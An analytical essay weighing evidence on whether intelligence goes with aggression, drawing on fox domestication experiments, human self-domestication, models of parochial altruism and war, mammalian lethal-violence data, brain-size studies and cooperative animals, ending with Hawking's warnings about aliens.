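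The speed is less surprising than it looks. By crossing foxes of different temperaments, swapping newborns between mothers and transplanting embryos, Trut's team estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against people was genetic. Breeders predict the change in one generation by multiplying the heritable share of the variation by the difference between the chosen parents and the average:

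change in offspring = heritability × parents' advantage

If the parents score 10 points above average for tameness, and the effects of their genes simply add together, the pups should average 3.5 points more than the previous generation. Ten generations of equally strong selection would add 35 points, as long as enough genetic variation remained.

Selection also changed the foxes' development and body chemistry. Unselected pups began to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but selected pups did so at nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' blood levels of corticosteroids, hormones that help an animal cope with stress, had fallen to slightly more than half those of a control group. By generations 28 to 30, the levels had halved again. The selected foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, which is thought to inhibit aggression.

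This evidence concerns fear and aggression towards people, whereas claim B concerns aggression within a species. Trut describes tame pups snarling fiercely at one another as they compete for a handler's attention. However, selection for tameness can also affect how animals behave towards their own species. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, notes that red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, became calmer and more socially tolerant when researchers bred them for reduced fear of humans.

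### Testing the foxes on human gestures

The anthropologist Brian Hare had found that dogs were better than wolves at using human gestures to find food. People may have bred from the dogs that understood them best, or the skill may have been a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. Belyaev's foxes could help distinguish between these explanations, because nobody had selected them for understanding people. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes four experiments that Hare and colleagues published in 2005.

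In the first, 11 selected foxes and 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old, had to find food in one of two bowls while an experimenter pointed and gazed at the one with the food. Over 18 trials, the foxes did as well as the puppies. When the experimenter gave no gesture, ten of the foxes did no better than chance, so they were not just smelling the food. In another experiment, selected and unselected foxes took the pointing test. Both groups beat chance, but the selected foxes did better.

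The other two experiments used toys. An experimenter touched one of two toys in front of 17 selected and 17 unselected foxes, then moved both within reach. The selected foxes tended to choose the toy the person had touched, while the unselected ones showed no such preference. When an object, rather than a hand, seemed to move the toy, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The foxes had evidently become tamer without losing the ability to learn from what others did, but it is less clear that they had become more intelligent. Unselected foxes could also follow a pointing gesture, and they did as well with the toys when no human hand was involved, so they may simply have been warier of people. *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* similarly reports that domesticated animals do better than their wild relatives only when the clues to a problem are social.

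Udell and colleagues object that the two groups of foxes were at different stages of development. Young foxes accept new companions most easily during a sensitive period, which ends at about 45 days in unselected foxes but lasts beyond three months in selected ones. When Hare tested them, the unselected foxes had left this period but many of the selected ones were still in it, so the same contact with people could have taught the selected foxes more. This is a good objection to the idea that the selected foxes had better social reasoning, but they could still do the task, and their longer sensitive period was itself a result of selection for tameness.

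Studies of wolves give a further reason not to equate skill at using human gestures with domestication. In 2002 Hare's team found that seven dogs outperformed seven wolves, but the team tested the dogs indoors and the wolves outdoors through a fence. Udell and colleagues report that pet dogs also did worse from behind a fence, and that wolves raised by people and in daily contact with them could outperform dogs under similar conditions. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that dolphins and seals with long experience of people can also use human gestures.

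None of these tests measures general problem-solving. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* raises the possibility that domestic animals gained social skills but lost some ability to solve physical problems alone. The scientific opinion on fur animals concludes that domestication has changed cognitive capacities only slightly. The gesture tests are therefore reasonable evidence that selection can make an animal gentler without making it much less intelligent, but they cannot rule out a small loss in abilities that Hare did not test.

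### The founders and the domestication syndrome

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into tame ones. In 1928 a Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding a fox calmly in his arms. Some of the Canadian foxes already had white patches or floppy ears.

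This history weakens Belyaev's theory of floppy ears and curled tails more than it weakens the evidence on tameness. His foxes had friendly ancestors, so he was strengthening an existing tendency. He might have had less success with a species that lacked it. His team also tried the experiment with river otters, but few bred in captivity and the project ended.

Biologists call the supposed package of side effects the "domestication syndrome". Lord and colleagues found that several of its features remained uncommon even in the selected foxes:

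| Feature | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The differences in white patches and curled tails look substantial, but both populations descended from few animals, so chance could have made a gene common in one and rare in the other. Also, no one had shown that, among the selected foxes, the tamest were the most likely to have these features. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, replied that such criteria were too strict and excluded changes found in nearly all domestic animals. Even if those changes are real, they may have another cause. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes them to changes in reproduction.

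### Smaller brains in domestic animals

Reduced brain size, one supposed part of the syndrome, matters more for claim B. Many domestic animals have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives, so perhaps selection against aggression reduces intelligence.

Experiments with junglefowl give this some support. In *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017) compared birds bred for high or low fear of humans. After five generations, the high-fear birds had heavier brains, even after correction for body weight. But in *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020) found that after ten generations the difference in chicks' relative brain size disappeared once they allowed for the way brains scale with bodies. The low-fear chicks also got used to something frightening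 more quickly when they had met it before, so any change in their brains had not made them worse at this kind of learning.

Comparisons between domestic and wild animals are often unreliable. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson point out that researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Pigs are the best-supported case of a reduction in brain size, but even wild and domestic pigs have interbred for a long time.

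Captivity could shrink brains for reasons unrelated to aggression, since an animal with regular meals and no predators has less use for a large brain. According to *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, mink that escaped from Polish fur farms regained almost all their relative braincase volume in under fifty years. It is unclear whether this happened because they had to fend for themselves again or because they may also have become wilder. The foxes are a better test because the selected and unselected animals lived in similar cages and ate similar food. Lord and colleagues report that the selected foxes' brains did not shrink.

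### Self-domestication in bonobos and humans

Gentler animals might also evolve without a breeder. In 2012 Hare, Victoria Wobber and the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed that bonobos had domesticated themselves. In their account, a more reliable food supply let females stay together and support one another, so aggressive males lost their advantage in mating. They interpreted bonobos' small skulls, pale lips and playful adults as side effects of selection against aggression. The 2026 comparison of zoo groups found no clear difference in overall aggression between bonobos and chimpanzees, which makes their proposal harder to believe.

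The hypothesis also has a human version. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) argues that selection against reactive aggression has been stronger in *Homo sapiens* over the last 300,000 years than in other human species. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) lists the physical evidence: lighter bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes and smaller cranial capacity.

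Behaviour supports the hypothesis more directly. In 2006 Wrangham, Michael Wilson and Martin Muller compared chimpanzees with people in small-scale societies. Death rates from violence between groups were similar, but preliminary figures suggested that chimpanzees physically attacked one another at least a hundred times as often as people did. People may therefore be unusually slow to hit a companion in anger but still capable of planning to kill an enemy.

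Wrangham's explanation is that coalitions killed the most violent men. Mobile hunter-gatherers usually have no equivalent of a chimpanzee alpha male, who keeps his rank partly by attacking challengers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports of such societies acting together against bullies, sometimes by killing them. If this went on for thousands of generations, men with quick tempers would have left fewer descendants. The executioners had to plan the killing together, agreeing on a victim and choosing a safe moment, so the same process would not have reduced proactive aggression. *Honor in the Wild* adds that self-control may have helped people both restrain their anger and carry out planned attacks.

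Even rare executions could have had this effect. Suppose that a gene variant makes men hot-tempered, and that one in a hundred male carriers is killed because of it before having children. Female carriers are unaffected, so the average disadvantage is half a per cent per generation. In a simple model, the variant would fall from 99 per cent of the population's copies of the gene to 1 per cent in about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years. This calculation shows only that executions could have reduced aggression, not that they did. Real tempers depend on many genes and on upbringing, and a bully who had dominated his group for years might have fathered many children before anyone killed him.

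*Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham conceding that nobody can measure past rates of execution. Chimpanzees are another difficulty. They have not become placid, although more than a third of the victims in the 2014 comparison belonged to the killers' own community, and Boehm thought that chimpanzees also singled out bullies. Wrangham answers in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* that only people could conspire, because language let them agree on a victim beforehand and kill even a powerful man at little risk. This is plausible, but speech leaves no fossils, so it is hard to check whether such conspiracies began at the right time.

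The bodily evidence is weaker still, because it depends on short faces and small teeth being signs of selection against aggression. If there is no domestication syndrome, these traits may have nothing to do with temperament. Softer food, for example, could explain smaller teeth.

Other researchers accept that people became less reactive but doubt that executions were the cause. Kimbrough and colleagues propose infanticide as another possible cause, and *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* (2026) lists changes in food, climate and childcare. *Human Social Evolution* rejects the comparison with domestic animals and argues that selection favoured emotional control, which people learn partly from one another. On that view, intelligence may have contributed directly to peace within the group. There is fairly good evidence that humans have low reactive aggression, but little for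 any particular cause.

Whether humans support claim B depends on which kind of aggression one counts. People seem to be more intelligent than chimpanzees and to commit far fewer everyday attacks, but their planned violence is at least as deadly.

### How altruism and war could evolve together

Killing a bully benefits the killers directly. War is harder to explain, because someone who stays at home can share in a victory without risking his life. Choi and Bowles (2007) used computer simulations in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* to ask how selection could still favour fighters.

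Each simulated person inherits two traits. One determines whether the person is altruistic towards the group, and the other determines whether the person is tolerant of outsiders or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial people who aren't altruistic won't risk death for their group, and tolerant altruists aren't hostile to outsiders.

Each trait is a disadvantage by itself. An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 adults in the group share. The altruist gets back less than 0.001, so anyone who contributes nothing does better. A parochial person misses out on peaceful contact with neighbours, which is worth up to 0.026 to a tolerant person. Because people with higher payoffs have more children, selection within each group works against both traits.

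War can reverse the result. Suppose parochial altruists make up 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another. In the model, the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference, 20 per cent. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, the survivors on the losing side die at 2.5 times the difference, so half of them die too. The winners' children then take the empty places. Evenly matched groups tend to avoid war, so the groups that win usually have many more parochial altruists than those they replace.

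The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch between the states in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The same population could therefore be peaceful or warlike for long periods, depending on its history.

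This is selection between groups, which is usually too weak to overcome selection within them. Here it can succeed because defeated groups lose so many members, even though a quarter of people move to another group each generation. Larger groups or more movement make the groups more alike and weaken the effect. Choi and Bowles also say they have not shown that genes for either trait exist. They add that upbringing can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

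The model also depends on how often people died in war. In its warlike state, war kills 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans more than three times as high, based on archaeological remains and recent hunter-gatherers. But in 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal attacks in 21 mobile foraging societies and found that more than half involved a single killer and a single victim. They classed most of the attacks as homicides or feuds rather than war. Nearly half of the attacks came from one society, so the sample is a poor guide to foragers in general.

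Skeletal evidence has not settled the dispute. At Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan at least 13,000 years old, about two-thirds of the roughly sixty people had healed or unhealed injuries, but such sites are rare. An arrow through soft tissue may leave no trace on the bones, while a famous massacre site can make a whole period look more violent than it was. If killings of every kind caused only about 2 per cent of early human deaths, as one comparison with other mammals suggests, war killed a smaller share of people than in the model's warlike state. War could still have shaped human evolution in some places, but the evidence does not show that it did so everywhere.

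### Self-sacrifice in war

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his unit is a problem for claim C, even though he belongs to an army that is trying to kill people. His sacrifice is neither peaceful nor self-preserving. He need not be protecting relatives, as a stinging honeybee is. The groups in Choi and Bowles's model are too large and mixed for kinship to explain the fighting, and a parochial altruist could expect to leave more descendants by giving up either altruism or hostility to outsiders.

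Real soldiers have many other reasons to fight, including pay, conscription, loyalty to friends and the punishment of deserters. For some, fighting may be safer than refusing. But the case against claim C doesn't require a gene for self-sacrifice, since people can also learn to value a cause or their companions above their lives.

Most soldiers take cover and hope to go home, so claim C is right that they value their lives. But a volunteer who put his own survival first would usually let others fight, and a species made up entirely of such individuals would find it hard to raise an army without coercion.

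## Killing and cooperation across mammals and birds

Apes, octopuses and foxes can show that intelligence and aggression sometimes vary separately, but these cases are too few to show whether the most intelligent animals are usually the most violent, as claim B implies. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) has the largest dataset on killing, covering 1,024 species, about a fifth of all mammals. The study examined whether humans kill one another more than their ancestry would predict. It was not designed to test intelligence, so its results bear on claim B only indirectly.

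### The comparison of 1,024 mammals

Gómez and colleagues compiled published data on the causes of more than four million deaths. For each species they calculated the lethal violence rate, the share of recorded deaths caused by members of the same species. These deaths included infanticide, cannibalism, fights between males and attacks by neighbouring groups. Almost 40 per cent of the species had at least one such death on record. After allowing for shared ancestry, the average rate was 0.30 per cent, or about one death in 330, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points.

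Many of the other species probably kill occasionally too. If 0.3 per cent of deaths are killings, a sample of 50 deaths has an 86 per cent chance of containing none. If 2 per cent are killings, the chance is still more than a third. Well over a third of the species in the comparison had 50 or fewer observations.

The rate also depends on what else kills the animals. Suppose two populations of 1,000 each lose one member a year to killing by their own species. If 50 animals die each year from all causes in the first and 500 in the second, the lethal violence rates are 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent, although the animals kill equally often. Intelligent mammals tend to be long-lived, so this measure makes them look more violent than a count of killings per year would.

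Even specialists can confuse killings as a share of all deaths with killings per head of population each year. Pagel (2016), in *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, a commentary published with the study, compared modern homicide rates of under 10 per 100,000 people with a predicted human rate of 2 per cent, and concluded that modern societies were about two hundred times less violent. But the 2 per cent is a share of deaths, whereas homicide rates are annual killings among the living. If 1,000 of every 100,000 people die each year, ten homicides are 1 per cent of deaths, or half the predicted rate.

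Related species tended to have similar rates, a pattern biologists call phylogenetic signal. If the signal is strong, knowing how often one lemur species kills helps you predict the rate for other lemurs much more than for bats. One measure of the signal, lambda, is 0 when close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and 1 when they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the family tree. For lethal violence, lambda was 0.60. A second measure, *K*, also equals 1 under random drift, but it was only 0.09, so related species do resemble each other, but less closely than lambda alone suggests. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, are close relatives whose rates differ a great deal.

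Phylogenetic signal matters to claim B because related species are not independent evidence. If the ancestor of monkeys and apes happened to be both clever and violent, hundreds of its descendants might have inherited both traits. A simple graph would then seem to show hundreds of cases supporting claim B, although the two traits had come together only once.

The same resemblance between relatives lets researchers estimate a trait in an ancestor, or in a species whose own figures they leave out. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) gives the example of ten closely related bird species, nine of which have crests. Their common ancestor probably had a crest too, because it is simpler to suppose that one species lost it than nine gained it separately. Gómez and colleagues used a numerical version of this reasoning to predict that 2 per cent of human deaths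 would be killings. They estimated 2.3 per cent for early primates and 1.8 per cent for the ancestor of the apes. The remains of prehistoric people were consistent with the prediction.

Killing was also more common in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in others. Humans are both social and territorial, and adding these traits to the model raised its prediction for humans from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. A fair test of claim B would have to account for both traits. If intelligent animals often live in groups, and animals in groups have more opportunities to kill, intelligence and killing could rise together without either affecting the other.

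### Primates, whales and mongooses

Primates have large brains and ranked high for lethal violence, which seems to support claim B. Whales and dolphins also have large brains, but they ranked low, along with bats, rabbits and hares. The low figure for whales may be misleading, because people rarely see how a whale dies. In *How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals* (Engelhaupt, 2016), the dolphin biologist Richard Connor makes this point and says that a dolphin might swim away from a fight apparently unharmed while bleeding to death internally.

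The species with the highest rates of killing are not obviously the most intelligent. Meerkats came first, with killings making up more than 19 per cent of deaths, according to Why Evolution Is True. Engelhaupt reports up to 17 per cent for some lemurs, 10 per cent for the yellow mongoose and about 8 per cent for hyenas. Apes do better than lemurs on spatial problems, and none of the five mongooses in the zoo experiment opened the puzzle box. This is only weak evidence against claim B, because five mongooses are very few, and extreme percentages are most likely in species with few recorded deaths, where two or three killings can change the percentage a lot.

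Human history is a better reason to doubt that intelligence sets the level of killing. Pagel notes that the share of violent deaths rose from about 2 per cent in the Palaeolithic samples to as much as 15 to 30 per cent in some samples from 3,000 to 500 years ago, though with great uncertainty. It then fell, to 1.33 per cent worldwide in the last century according to Engelhaupt. Pagel thinks these changes were probably too quick to be genetic. People's ability to learn and solve problems is also unlikely to have risen and fallen with them. Gómez and colleagues link the changes to political organisation, since chiefdoms had high rates of violent death and states had low ones.

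### What the comparison lumps together

The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes objected in *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016) that aggression is not a single trait that researchers can trace through a family tree. He also doubted the data, because the study described hamsters and horses as seemingly peaceful and reported little killing among whales. He accepted the 2 per cent figure for early humans, but thought the later rise showed that social conditions mattered more than inheritance.

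The objection about lumping is strong. The count even includes young that died because their mothers abandoned them and animals that others injured by accident, neither of which is aggression in the ordinary sense. Majolo and colleagues add that infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults have different functions. A male that kills an infant may be able to mate with its mother sooner, while a cannibal gets food. If intelligence made one kind of killing more common and another rarer, the total might not change.

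Wrangham told Engelhaupt that most killing by other primates is infanticide, whereas humans often kill adults, as do only a few other species, such as wolves, lions and spotted hyenas. Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías (2021), in *Killing conspecific adults in mammals*, tested this by looking for killings of animals other than infants in 1,384 species, and found them in 352, far more than Wrangham's remark suggests. But they could identify deliberate killing in only 47 of these species: 24 rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. In males, most deaths seemed to be accidents in fights over mates.

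Males killed adults in 320 species and females in 133. Killing by males was more common where males were larger than females and where they had weapons such as antlers or large canines, but it was unrelated to group size. The 2016 study had found more killing in social species. Infanticide may account for much of that difference, though neither study tested this. Females killed adults in 24 per cent of the species in which infanticide occurs and in 4 per cent of the others, probably because they were defending their young. Neither kind of killing requires much intelligence, since a stag can kill a rival without planning to and a mother need only recognise a threat to her offspring.

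Records of this kind are far from complete. More than a thousand species had no known killing of adults, but only 195 of these met the researchers' standards for being well studied. When Majolo and colleagues checked the primates a few years later, they found that seven species listed as non-killers did kill adults.

In *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson argued that a rate of 2 per cent might reflect an ability to kill rather than an inborn tendency. Pagel had answered a similar objection by pointing out that animals adapt genetically to the conditions they live in for long periods. A wolf raised among sheep, he wrote, would probably turn on them one day. This is a reasonable argument for some inherited influence, but wolves hunt sheep, so the example concerns predation, not killing within a species. Ferguson also cited *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a relative of early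 humans from about 4.4 million years ago. Its males had small canines and were only slightly larger than females, which suggests that they fought one another less than many male primates do. If so, the rate of killing need not have stayed near 2 per cent from the ancestral ape to modern humans.

### Weapons and brains in hoofed mammals

Very few studies have directly tested whether brain size or cognition is related to aggression. No large study seems to have compared rates of lethal violence with either brain size or cognitive test scores, although researchers have published all three for many mammals. The closest comparison among mammals is between brain size and weapons.

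Horns, antlers and tusks take energy to grow, and so do brains. Lopez, Tupas and Stankowich (2023), in *Brains vs Brawn*, asked whether males that put more energy into weapons have less left for their brains. They measured 413 museum skulls from 29 species of ruminants, the group that includes deer, antelopes, sheep and cattle. They measured brain volume by filling each skull with beads and pouring the beads into a measuring cylinder. They calculated an encephalization quotient from the length of the skull, and a similar quotient for the weapons.

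The more a species' males exceeded its females in relative weapon size, the smaller the males' brains tended to be compared with the females'. This held for horned and tusked species separately, but not for the 13 species with antlers. In a comparison of males across species, those with relatively large weapons did not have relatively small brains.

Lopez and colleagues interpret the result as a possible trade-off between weapons and brains, but part of the result may be an artefact of the quotient. Males with large weapons are often much bigger than females, and within a species, brain size rises only slowly with body size. If males are 50 per cent heavier than females, the traditional exponent of two-thirds gives them an expected brain mass 31 per cent higher. But if brain mass follows the exponent of 0.27 that *A farewell to EQ* proposes for primates, the males' brains are only 12 per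 cent heavier. Their quotient is then about 15 per cent lower than the females', even if growing weapons did not reduce their brain size. Lopez and colleagues used skull length instead of body mass, and ruminants are not primates, so the size of the error could be quite different. Still, a comparison that separated weapon size from the difference in body size would be more convincing.

Even a real trade-off would count only modestly against claim B, because species with large weapons do not necessarily fight often. In the Hawk-Dove game, more dangerous weapons make fights rarer. Lopez and colleagues suggest that animals with conspicuous antlers or horns may need more intelligence because they judge one another from a distance before deciding whether to fight. Tusked species, which tend to live in dense cover and slash at close quarters with little display beforehand, had smaller brains relative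 to body size than antlered species.

### Fish bred for larger brains

Belyaev changed his foxes' aggression and others later tested their understanding, whereas a team in Sweden bred guppies for brain size and then observed their behaviour. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how the researchers let each pair produce at least two clutches, then killed the parents to weigh their brains. They bred from the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length, and repeated this to produce three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. After five generations, the large-brained fish had relative brain sizes 15.4 per cent greater and 11.9 per cent more neurons than the small-brained fish, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

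The large-brained guppies did better at some tasks but not others. Females did better in a test of number learning. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed what that result meant, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended it. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reported that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But brain size did not predict the strategies that females used when the rewarded choice kept changing, and De Meester, Brimaud and colleagues (2025) found that guppies do not need large brains to recognise individuals.

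Their temperament changed as well. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014, *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*) put fish one at a time into an unfamiliar round tank. Large-brained fish settled down sooner and explored more, and large-brained females spent more time in the exposed centre. Large-brained fish also released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined in a brightly lit beaker. The researchers call this a "proactive" personality, which is different from proactive aggression. In other species, bold animals of this type are often more aggressive, so a defender of claim B could cite this result, but the experiment did not measure aggression.

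A later experiment by van der Bijl, Buechel and colleagues (2018), *Revisiting the social brain hypothesis*, came closer. They staged contests between pairs of males from the large-brained and small-brained lines, and predicted that the loser's brain size would matter more than the winner's, because a contest ends when the loser gives up. As predicted, one male became dominant much sooner when the loser had a large brain, while the winner's brain size made no difference. The result was fairly robust when van der Bijl reran the analysis with 45 combinations of settings in a supplement, *Large brain losers*. The effect remained significant in 36 of them and never reversed.

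Large-brained males probably gave up sooner because they realised sooner that they were losing. This fits the theory of contests, in which better assessment prevents hopeless fights. They might also have had another reason, such as caring less about rank. The experiment measured how long it took to settle which fish was dominant, not how many bites each delivered. Open aggression in these contests usually came late and from one side only, so surrendering early might have spared the loser a beating or only made it happen sooner. The experiment is still the most direct evidence available on how a larger brain affects a fight, and it does not suggest that a larger brain prolongs one.

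### Six clever animals that also cooperate

Individual species can show how intelligence, cooperation and violence interact, which a correlation across a thousand species cannot. The six kinds of animal in the table are well-known examples of intelligence or teamwork, not a random sample, so they are not enough by themselves to test claim B.

| Animal | Evidence of cognition | Cooperation or risky help | Violence towards their own species |
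|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Learn to wait for a partner before pulling a rope | Adults gather round calves when lions threaten | Males in musth sometimes kill each other |
| Bottlenose dolphins | Answer copies of their own signature whistle | Males form lasting alliances | Alliances fight rivals and coerce females |
| Killer whales | Swim in formation to wash seals off ice | Mothers share fish with grown sons | A male and his mother killed another female's newborn |
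| Spotted hyenas | Solve a two-rope problem without training | Clan members mob lions together | Clans fight, and females kill clan-mates' cubs |
| Meerkats | Give pups prey that suits their age | Helpers go without food to guard pups | Females kill one another's pups, and groups fight |
| Ravens | Hide food more carefully when a rival could be watching | Young birds gather to feed at a defended carcass | Resident pairs attack intruders |

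Elephants and hyenas have faced similar tests of cooperation. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues threaded a single rope round a table of food so that two Asian elephants had to each pull one end at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive. One young female saved effort by standing on her end of the rope while her partner pulled. Christine Drea and Allisa Carter reported in 2009 that pairs of captive spotted hyenas quickly learned, without training, to pull two ropes together.

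Meerkats teach their pups to handle prey, but this may take less intelligence than it seems to. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported in 2006 that helpers give pups safe practice by bringing them dead scorpions at first, then live ones without their stings, and finally intact ones. The helpers choose prey in response to the pups' begging calls, which change with age. When the researchers played recordings of older pups to a group with young ones, the helpers brought more live prey. Meerkats can therefore teach without understanding what a pup knows, so their record of killing is hardly evidence that exceptional intelligence leads to violence.

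Ravens give stronger evidence of reasoning about others. In an experiment that Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues published in 2016, ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. They later hid food while recorded raven calls played in that room. When the peephole was open, they behaved as though another bird could see them, although no bird was there. The Machiavellian hypothesis predicts this kind of ability, but ravens use it to keep their food without a fight.

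### Allies against outsiders

Cooperation often makes violence possible. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, male bottlenose dolphins work in pairs or trios to keep a female with them, and may threaten, charge or bite her if she tries to leave. Several of these teams form a larger alliance, which steals females from rival alliances and defends its own. The males rely on partners they may have known for decades. Experiments published by Stephanie King and Vincent Janik in 2013 suggest how dolphins keep track of one another. Each dolphin develops its own whistle and tends to call back when it hears a copy, much as a person answers to a name.

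An even clearer example comes from killer whales off Vancouver Island, where Jared Towers and colleagues watched an adult male kill a newborn from another family in 2016. He seized the calf by the tail and kept it from surfacing until it died. His mother helped by blocking the calf's mother, who rammed the male to try to save it. Losing a calf can make a female ready to breed again sooner, so the male might have gained a chance to mate, and his mother a grandchild. If that is the explanation, the bond that leads killer whale mothers to feed their grown sons also led this one to help her son kill. One observed case is limited evidence, however, and killer whale populations differ greatly in their habits. The whales that wash seals off ice live in the Antarctic, and the mothers that share salmon belong to fish-eating families in the North Pacific.

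Spotted hyenas use numbers more cautiously. When Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues played them the calls of unknown hyenas, the listeners became more vigilant as the number of callers rose, and approached more readily when they outnumbered the callers. Young ravens benefit from numbers too. In Maine, Bernd Heinrich and John Marzluff found that a resident pair can drive a few young ravens from a carcass but not a large group. Young birds that find a defended carcass attract others and share it with them, which gets them food they could not win alone.

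Majolo and colleagues suggest that animals that attack their neighbours might spare adults of their own group because these are allies in future fights, whereas killing an outsider may win territory. Killing an infant of the group may still benefit the killer, because the infant cannot yet fight and may compete with the killer's own young for food or helpers. Hyenas and meerkats fit this reasoning, since females of both species kill infants in their own groups. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because primate species that kill adult outsiders are also more likely to kill adults of their own group.

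Violence also depends on circumstances that have little to do with intelligence. In the 1990s, at South Africa's Pilanesberg reserve, young male elephants that had grown up without older bulls killed more than forty white rhinoceroses. They had come into musth, the state in which male elephants fight one another, at an unusually early age. After managers brought in six older bulls, the young males spent less time in musth and the killing stopped. Killing another species is not aggression as defined here, but the case shows how strongly the presence of older bulls can affect musth in younger males.

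Parrots vary in a similar way. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern reported that African grey parrots passed tokens to a neighbour that could exchange them for food, even when they got nothing back at the time. Blue-headed macaws rarely did so. Green-rumped parrotlets in Venezuela nest in holes, which are scarce, and some kill another pair's nestlings and take over the nest. The shortage of holes is a more likely reason for the parrotlets' violence than their intelligence, and it would be hard to explain the differences among the three species by how intelligent each one is.

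Cooperative groups need not attack outsiders. Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, and the females live in family units that belong to larger clans, each with its own patterns of clicks. Clans may use the same waters, but they seem to avoid one another instead of fighting. Sperm whales can also risk their own safety to protect members of their unit. In 1997 Robert Pitman and colleagues watched killer whales attack a group of nine off California. The sperm whales formed a circle with their heads together and their tails outwards. When the attackers dragged one out, others left the circle to bring it back, although this exposed them to attack.

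## Applying the argument to extraterrestrial species

Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial species, so predictions of how one would behave have to rest on human history, evolutionary theory or strategy. An alien attack on humans would be more like hunting or clearing a forest than like aggression within a species. A species could be gentle among its own members and still destroy us, so claims A and B, even if true, would be weak evidence that aliens are dangerous.

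### Hawking's warnings

Stephen Hawking gave his best-known warning about aliens in a 2010 television series. As Moskowitz reported in *If Aliens Exist, They May Come to Get Us, Stephen Hawking Says*, Hawking imagined a species that had used up its own planet and wandered through space in enormous ships, "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?*, he told The Times of London that we only had to look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might become something we wouldn't want to meet.

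In July 2015 he helped to launch Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year search for alien signals. In a transcript in Scientific American's *Betting Lots of Quatloos on the Search for Alien Civilizations, Part 2*, he gave two reasons for avoiding contact: technologically advanced peoples had usually harmed less advanced ones, and a civilisation that read our messages might be billions of years ahead of us and value us no more than we value bacteria. In an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País that year, he mentioned the nomads again and compared their arrival to Columbus's.

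The comparison with bacteria is the stronger argument because it requires only that aliens be powerful and indifferent, while the nomad argument also requires them to want what we have. Columbus crossed an ocean to reach people whose land, gold and labour Europeans could use, but it is much less clear what a species capable of interstellar travel would need from Earth. Jill Tarter, a leading figure in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, made this objection in 2012, and Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* quotes her as saying that such visitors would not need slaves, food or other planets. But people often take things they don't need, and Hawking's nomads might dismantle Earth just because it was on their way.

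Hawking said in 2015 that technological intelligence had appeared only once on Earth. He meant that such intelligence might be rare, but having only one example is also a reason to be careful about using humans as a guide to other technological species.

### An argument from human evolution

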